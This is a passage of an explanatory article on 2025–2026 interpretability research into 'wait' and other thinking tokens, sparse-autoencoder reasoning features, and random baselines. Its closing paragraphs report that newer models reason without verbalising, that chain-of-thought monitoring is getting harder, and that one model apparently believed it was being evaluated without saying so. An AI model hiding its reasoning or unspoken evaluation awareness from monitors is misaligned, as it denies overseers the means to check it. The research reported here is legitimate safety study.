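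They argue theoretically that the bounds on the error rate fall as the activations hold more information about the answer. These bounds depend on the information each step adds to the previous ones, but the HSIC scores treat each step separately, so a peak could reflect information the model already held.

The team tested the role of these tokens more directly by stopping the models from writing them. Accuracy on maths problems fell significantly, while blocking the same number of randomly chosen other tokens made little difference. This may be a weak control, since most tokens in a vocabulary are rare and blocking them would hardly affect a model's output. The decline was also uneven, partly because the models used substitutes. With "Wait" blocked, a model might write "But wait" instead.

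In the same month, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) reported nearly the opposite in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*. They blocked 17 words, including "wait", "hmm", "but", "maybe" and "check", and all tokens containing them. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the change in length in brackets, averaged over five runs.

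| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | +4.3 (−30%) | −2.0 (−16%) | +1.3 (−31%) |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | +6.0 (−29%) | −0.7 (−26%) | +3.3 (−23%) |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.8 (−13%) | +2.0 (−16%) | −2.2 (−14%) |

The models still checked their work, but less often. In one case, Qwen3-32B normally derived essentially the same algebra five times, but made two short checks with the words blocked.

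The two teams did not block the same words. Qian and colleagues give a filtered list of 15 thinking tokens for another experiment, and only five of them ("hmm", "wait", "but", "now" and "maybe") are on Wang and colleagues' list. The rest include "so", "let", "I", "if" and "then", which are hard to avoid in any mathematical explanation. Blocking such words may account for some of the lost accuracy.

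Training probably also matters. All three models in the table were trained with reinforcement learning, while five of the six that Qian and colleagues analysed were distilled. When Wang and colleagues tried their method on distilled Qwen3 models, accuracy fell by more than five points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. They think distilled models depend on the form of the traces they copied, so removing the words disrupts their reasoning. But the distilled models had 4 to 14 billion parameters and the comparison model had 32 billion, so size could also explain the difference.

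Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, complicate both explanations. They penalised eight thinking tokens in R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which is both distilled and very small. Its responses became about 1,000 tokens shorter, but its accuracy on MATH-500 hardly changed. The difficulty of the problems may explain the stable accuracy, because Wang and colleagues' distilled models also coped well on the easier AMC problems and struggled on AIME. With the penalty, fewer responses failed by checking endlessly or reaching the length limit, which could have hidden some harm.

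Ding and colleagues found twice as many thinking tokens in wrong answers as in right ones. This doesn't show that the tokens cause errors, since hard problems would produce more thinking tokens and more errors. In 100 responses that originally contained no "wait", inserting the word once made further "waits" about 100 times more likely over the next 20 positions. This result is more useful for interpreting steering, because it means a direction that only triggers the first "wait" could start a series of them. Ma and colleagues later used inserted tokens to test SAE features.

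Much of this checking may be redundant even in larger models. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) examined three 32-billion-parameter models, one of them distilled from R1. In 84% to 89% of responses, the model proposed only one distinct answer but proposed it five to nine times on average before stopping.

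### Longer reasoning with worse answers

Troitskii and colleagues also steered the model with their "wait" features. Many of the features that promote the word quickly led to strings like "WaitWait". Their best guess is that these features contribute directly to the word, and they say it is unclear whether the features can also trigger any particular pattern of reasoning. The suppressing features had more varied effects, such as making the model start over or express uncertainty.

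They tested four features on 100 MATH-500 problems for which R1-Llama-8B had used "wait". Each time, they added a vector 1.5 times as long as the activation, but only over the first 100 tokens. Without steering, the model got 81 right.

| Feature | Effect on "wait" | Accuracy | Change in median length |
|---|---|---|---|
| #188 | Suppresses | 84% | +28% |
| #744 | Suppresses | 81% | +39% |
| #25929 | Suppresses | 79% | +21% |
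| #31748 | Promotes | 61% | +45% |

The drop to 61% is unlikely to be due to chance. Even in the least favourable case, where steering fixed all 19 wrong answers and broke 39 right ones, a two-sided sign test would give p ≈ 0.01. The strength of the steering can't explain the drop either, because equally strong steering along the other three directions left accuracy roughly unchanged. So more reasoning is not a sign of better reasoning, even when it comes from a feature linked to "wait". Three features that suppress "wait" also made the responses longer, so promoting the word does not fully explain the added length.

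Cheng and colleagues offer the best evidence so far that something other than vocabulary underlies backtracking. Each time a model proposed an answer, they appended a sentence asking it to rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They then computed a vector by subtracting the mean activation for low ratings from the mean for high ratings. Although this vector came from ratings rather than from passages labelled as backtracking, it changed the probability of backtracking words. In the model distilled from R1, subtracting the vector raised the probability of a backtracking word right after a proposed answer by 40 percentage points, and adding it lowered the probability by 34.

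A vector computed from the difference between final and earlier proposals affected backtracking about as much as the confidence vector did, but it hardly changed the confidence ratings. This suggests that confidence influences backtracking and is distinct from it. When Cheng and colleagues added the confidence vector from the middle of a response onwards, the three models wrote about 1,300 fewer tokens on average, with little loss of accuracy. The ratings themselves were only weakly related to whether a model stopped. Their rank correlation within a response was 0.22, and the maximum possible was 0.57 because of the imbalance between stopping and continuing.

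## The 2026 tests of whether the features track reasoning or words

A feature that only detects reflective vocabulary could have passed the search by Galichin and colleagues. Ma and colleagues, at UC Berkeley and UCSF, published a way to check for this at the machine learning conference ICML 2026. They tested SAEs for six models, including AIRI's SAE for layer 19 of R1-Llama-8B.

### Injected words and paraphrases

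Ma and colleagues count a feature as a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three criteria:

- It is reliably active on text that involves reasoning and much less active on other text.
- It stays inactive on text that merely contains phrases common in reasoning, such as "therefore" or "let us consider".
- It stays active when someone rewrites the reasoning in different words but keeps the logic.

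To find candidates, they ran each model on 64-token passages from two collections of reasoning traces and from the Pile, a large collection of general text. One of the reasoning collections, s1K, consists of 1,000 hard maths problems with traces. The other, General Inquiry, has 6,000 questions on many subjects. They recorded each feature's highest strength in each passage and compared the two kinds of text with Cohen's d:

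d = (mean on reasoning text − mean on other text) / pooled standard deviation

They kept the 100 features with the highest d for each collection. With the AIRI SAE, their average d was 0.68 on s1K and 0.78 on General Inquiry, so the candidates distinguish reasoning traces from general text, though with a lot of overlap.

For the second criterion, the team found the tokens on which each feature activates most strongly and inserted a few of them into the general text, typically three in a 64-token passage. They tried eight ways of inserting the tokens, such as putting them at the start or scattering them, and classified each feature by its largest response. The table shows the results for the AIRI SAE.

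| Response to injected tokens | Cohen's d | s1K | General Inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 46 | 25 |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12 | 14 |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 19 | 20 |
| Negligible | Below 0.2 | 23 | 41 |

In total, 77 of the 100 candidates responded on s1K and 59 on General Inquiry. The responses were large for 46 and 25 of them, respectively. (The 46 in the first row is unrelated to the AIRI team's 46 features.) The small responses are probably real, since each comparison used 500 passages per condition, but they don't show that words explain the feature, because at d = 0.2 the inserted tokens raise its average strength by only a fifth of a standard deviation.

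The test also can't fully separate a word from its meaning. Inserting "maybe" into a news report makes it express a little more doubt, and a feature that really tracks doubt might respond to that. Three stray tokens at the start of a passage express very little, though. In the one Gemma configuration for which the team gives a breakdown, adding tokens this way worked best for about 70% of the features.

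The team then used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to search for counterexamples to up to 20 of the unresponsive features per collection. They gave Gemini the tokens and passages that activated a feature most strongly, and it generated a hypothesis about what the feature detects. It then wrote non-reasoning text that fitted the hypothesis and paraphrased the reasoning passages in a different style. The non-reasoning text counted against the feature if it activated the feature at more than half of its maximum strength on reasoning text. A paraphrase counted against the feature if activation fell below 5% of that maximum. After up to ten rounds, Gemini gave a verdict on the feature.

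None of the 40 features examined from the AIRI SAE passed. Gemini classified 33 of them as confounds with high confidence. It did so for only 14 of the 20 features from s1K, the lowest share in the main experiments. None of the 365 features examined across all six models passed. In the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, 83 and 67 of the 100 candidates responded to injected tokens, slightly more than in the reasoning model, though the SAE and layer were different.

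### Would a real reasoning feature pass?

The published counterexamples come from Gemma-3-4B. One of its features was active on a trace about Jane, who has seven stickers and gives four away. The writer says they need to examine the numbers, then works out which operation to use. The feature was also active on a passage about stocking a break room with coffee, written in the same "I first… Next, I…" style. It was nearly inactive on a paraphrase of the trace that began "Solving the sticker problem requires basic arithmetic" and then stated the subtraction.

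The coffee passage is good evidence that the feature tracks a style of narration. The sticker paraphrase is weaker evidence because it keeps the arithmetic but leaves out the writer's deliberation. The features in the AIRI study supposedly represent uncertainty, exploration and reflection. A paraphrase that goes straight to the solution removes all three, so a genuine uncertainty feature should not activate on it. A fairer test would keep the doubt and change the wording, for example by replacing "Wait, let me check" with "This total looks suspicious, so I'll add it up again".

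It is also unclear how strict the procedure is. Ma and colleagues don't report trying it on features with a well-established meaning, and many of these might also fail if a capable model had ten rounds to find counterexamples. They acknowledge that they test features only individually. Reasoning could be spread across many features, or one feature could respond both to a word and to some aspect of the reasoning.

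The main limit on applying Ma and colleagues' results to the AIRI study is that they selected their candidate features differently. Their score favours anything that distinguishes reasoning traces from general text, which could include mathematical notation, whereas ReasonScore mostly compares tokens within the same traces. Ma and colleagues don't list the AIRI features they tested, so the overlap with the 46 is unknown. It could be small, because changing the collection of reasoning traces replaced most of the candidates even when the score stayed the same. In the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features from one collection were also in the top 100 from the other.

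Still, there is little reason to expect the 46 features to do better on the injection test, because the AIRI team selected them for activity around particular words. Testing them directly would take little compute. Ma and colleagues needed about an hour on one GPU to find and inject 100 candidates, and about two hours for the counterexamples. Neither team reports running these tests on the 46, and the AIRI team does not appear to have published a direct reply.

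The new study provides little evidence about AIRI's steering results. Ma and colleagues steered only Gemma-3-12B, using its top three features at the AIRI team's strength of γ = 2. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was 26.7% without steering and 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7% with the three features. On GPQA Diamond it fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. In the abstract, Ma and colleagues call these "minimal changes", which is hard to reconcile with a drop of 24 points. Guessing among GPQA's four options would give about 25%, so the steered model probably often failed to give a usable answer. Most of AIRI's 46 features didn't raise accuracy either, so three features chosen without regard to their effect on accuracy could easily all fail to raise it.

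### Why an SAE might prefer words

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect SAEs to pick up verbal cues. They model an activation during reasoning as

h = a v + b g

where v is a cue direction that is the same in every reasoning trace, such as one for "wait", and g is everything that varies between traces. The varied part is random and spreads evenly over n other directions, all at right angles to each other and to v. They assume a perfect dictionary W that contains every one of these directions, and consider the code z that minimises

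‖h − Wz‖² + λ Σ |z_i|

The solution moves every strength towards zero by λ/2, and anything smaller than λ/2 becomes zero. The cue loses this amount only once. The varied part consists of n components with a typical size of b/√n, so as n grows, more and more of them fall below the threshold. The theorem limits the share of the varied part's energy (its squared length) that the code can recover on average:

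share ≤ √(2/π) × e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = (λ/b) × √n / 2

Suppose a and b are both 1 and λ is 0.2, so the threshold is 0.1. The last column uses the exact formula from the team's proof.

| Dimensions of varied content (n) | Typical component | Upper limit on share recovered | Exact average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 48% | 15% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 5% | 1% |
| 900 | 0.03 | 0.3% | 0.04% |

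The cue keeps a strength of 0.9, or 81% of its energy, however large n is. An SAE could therefore represent "wait" well and lose nearly all of the reasoning that goes with it, even with a perfect dictionary.

However, the algebra doesn't require the cue to be a word. An SAE could just as easily represent an internal signal that the last step looks wrong, provided the signal always had the same direction. The theorem shows what an SAE would lose if reasoning had no such stable component, but whether it has one is an empirical question. Cheng and colleagues' confidence vector, which came from the language model's ratings of its own answers, is some evidence that it does. Real SAEs also have many more features than dimensions, and could learn separate features for common kinds of reasoning. Ma and colleagues present their theoretical model as motivation for their experiments and say that it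 doesn't fully describe how SAEs train.

### Random baselines from Tutubalina's own group

In February 2026, five of the AIRI study's seven authors posted a broader challenge to SAEs, with Anton Korznikov as first author and Tutubalina as last. Korznikov and colleagues cite the AIRI study in a table of the claimed benefits of SAEs, and examine whether the usual evidence for such claims can distinguish a trained SAE from a partly random one. They do not test the reasoning features or R1-Llama-8B.

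They first built artificial activations from known directions and trained four types of SAE on them. Three types recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, although they explained about 71% of the variance. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each token, recovered 43%. The test did not include the older type of SAE that the AIRI team used, which penalizes the sum of feature strengths.

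The toy SAE that rebuilt (3, 4, 2) as 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1) shows how an SAE can reconstruct well with wrong directions. If the model's real directions were the three axes, the correct strengths would be 3, 4 and 2. The SAE's version would still have no error, and its penalty would be lower because its strengths add up to 7 instead of 9. But its direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) would be a blend of two real ones.

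The true directions in a real model are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with three versions whose training was restricted. In the first, the decoder's directions were random and fixed. In the second, they could move only within about 37 degrees of their random starting points (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). In the third, the encoder was random and fixed, so training could not change when each feature is active.

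The team used three main tests. For interpretability, GPT-4o-mini described a feature from passages where it was active, and a second copy used the description to predict whether the feature was active in other passages. For concept prediction, a simple classifier had to recognise a concept, such as a review's sentiment, from a single feature. For causal editing, the team replaced some of the feature strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The edit succeeded if the model then placed Paris in Japan but still gave French as the language spoken there.

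The headline result is that the baselines nearly matched the trained SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on concept prediction and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The appendix gives a more mixed picture. These are the averages for one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B:

| Version | Variance explained | Concept prediction | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
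| Directions near random start | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions random and fixed | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder random and fixed | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The 0.69 and 0.73 come from different baselines, and neither baseline matches the trained SAE on both tests. Across two models and three layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on these two tests, though some comparisons involved weaker variants that the main experiments leave out.

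The baseline that keeps directions near their random start is also less random than it sounds. Its limit lets training turn a direction into 0.8 times the random start plus 0.6 times any direction at right angles to it. The result can have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a real feature, compared with about 0.02 by chance. A stricter limit of 0.95 still allows about 0.31. Under that limit, causal editing fell only to 0.68 and concept prediction to 0.64, so these scores do hold up well with mostly random directions.

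The interpretability result also needs caution because the score depends on when a feature is active. The encoder determines this, and training could freely adjust the encoder in both versions with restricted directions. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

Heap et al. (2026), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the SAE. The SAEs got similar interpretability and reconstruction scores on random and trained models. Heap et al. recommend random baselines as a routine check.

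The conclusion of the AIRI group's paper changed over the year. In the first version, Korznikov and colleagues wrote that SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In the abstract on the ICML 2026 site, they conclude instead that "current evaluation metrics are insufficient to certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features". In their November revision, they add that this is "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". The milder conclusion fits the evidence better, because if a test can't distinguish a good SAE from a bad one, a tie doesn't show that the trained SAE is bad.

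This still weakens part of the case for the reasoning features. Galichin and colleagues relied on passages that looked meaningful to human readers and on interventions that changed the output, and partly random SAEs can produce both. The effects of steering on output length still hold, but the claim that the steering vector is one of the model's own directions for a concept such as uncertainty is in doubt.

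A direct check would be to train a partly random SAE on the same layer-19 activations, rank its features by ReasonScore, and see whether the top-ranked ones look as convincing and steer the model as effectively as the original SAE's features. Korznikov and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison for new types of SAE, and each of their SAEs took about 12 hours to train on one GPU.

### Beyond single words

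One response to the problem is to analyse longer stretches of text. Venhoff and colleagues did this with a small SAE that sorted whole sentences into categories. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) present preliminary work by Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson on "turn-averaged" SAEs, which use a whole turn of a conversation as the unit. Averaging dilutes any signal tied to one word. If a feature is active only on "wait" in a 25-token sentence, its average strength over the sentence is a twenty-fifth of its strength on that word. But averaging doesn't dilute a chatty style that runs through the whole passage, so paraphrase tests are still needed.

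The features' link to words may not be a problem for people who mainly want to control a model. In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) first keep only the features that make a reasoning strategy's keywords more likely, which eliminates over 99% of the SAE's features. They then rank the remaining features by how well steering with them produces the strategy. This controlled the models over 15% better than existing methods, and redirecting models from wrong paths raised accuracy by seven percentage points.

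The second step tests what a feature does, which improves on choosing features by their activity alone. But the first step selects features because they promote particular words, so it would probably discard a direction like Ward and colleagues' base-model vector, which induces backtracking without directly promoting "wait".

All of these methods also need the model to write down its reasoning, and newer models can do more without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If a model reconsiders a step without writing "wait" or a similar word, ReasonScore has nothing to measure, and a labelling model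 like GPT-4o has no passage to label as backtracking.

Anthropic has been developing a method that doesn't start from a list of words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in ordinary language and another copy to rebuild the activation from the description. Applied to Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. Because the training rewards only accurate reconstruction, a plausible description can still be wrong, so the team corroborated these cases with independent methods.
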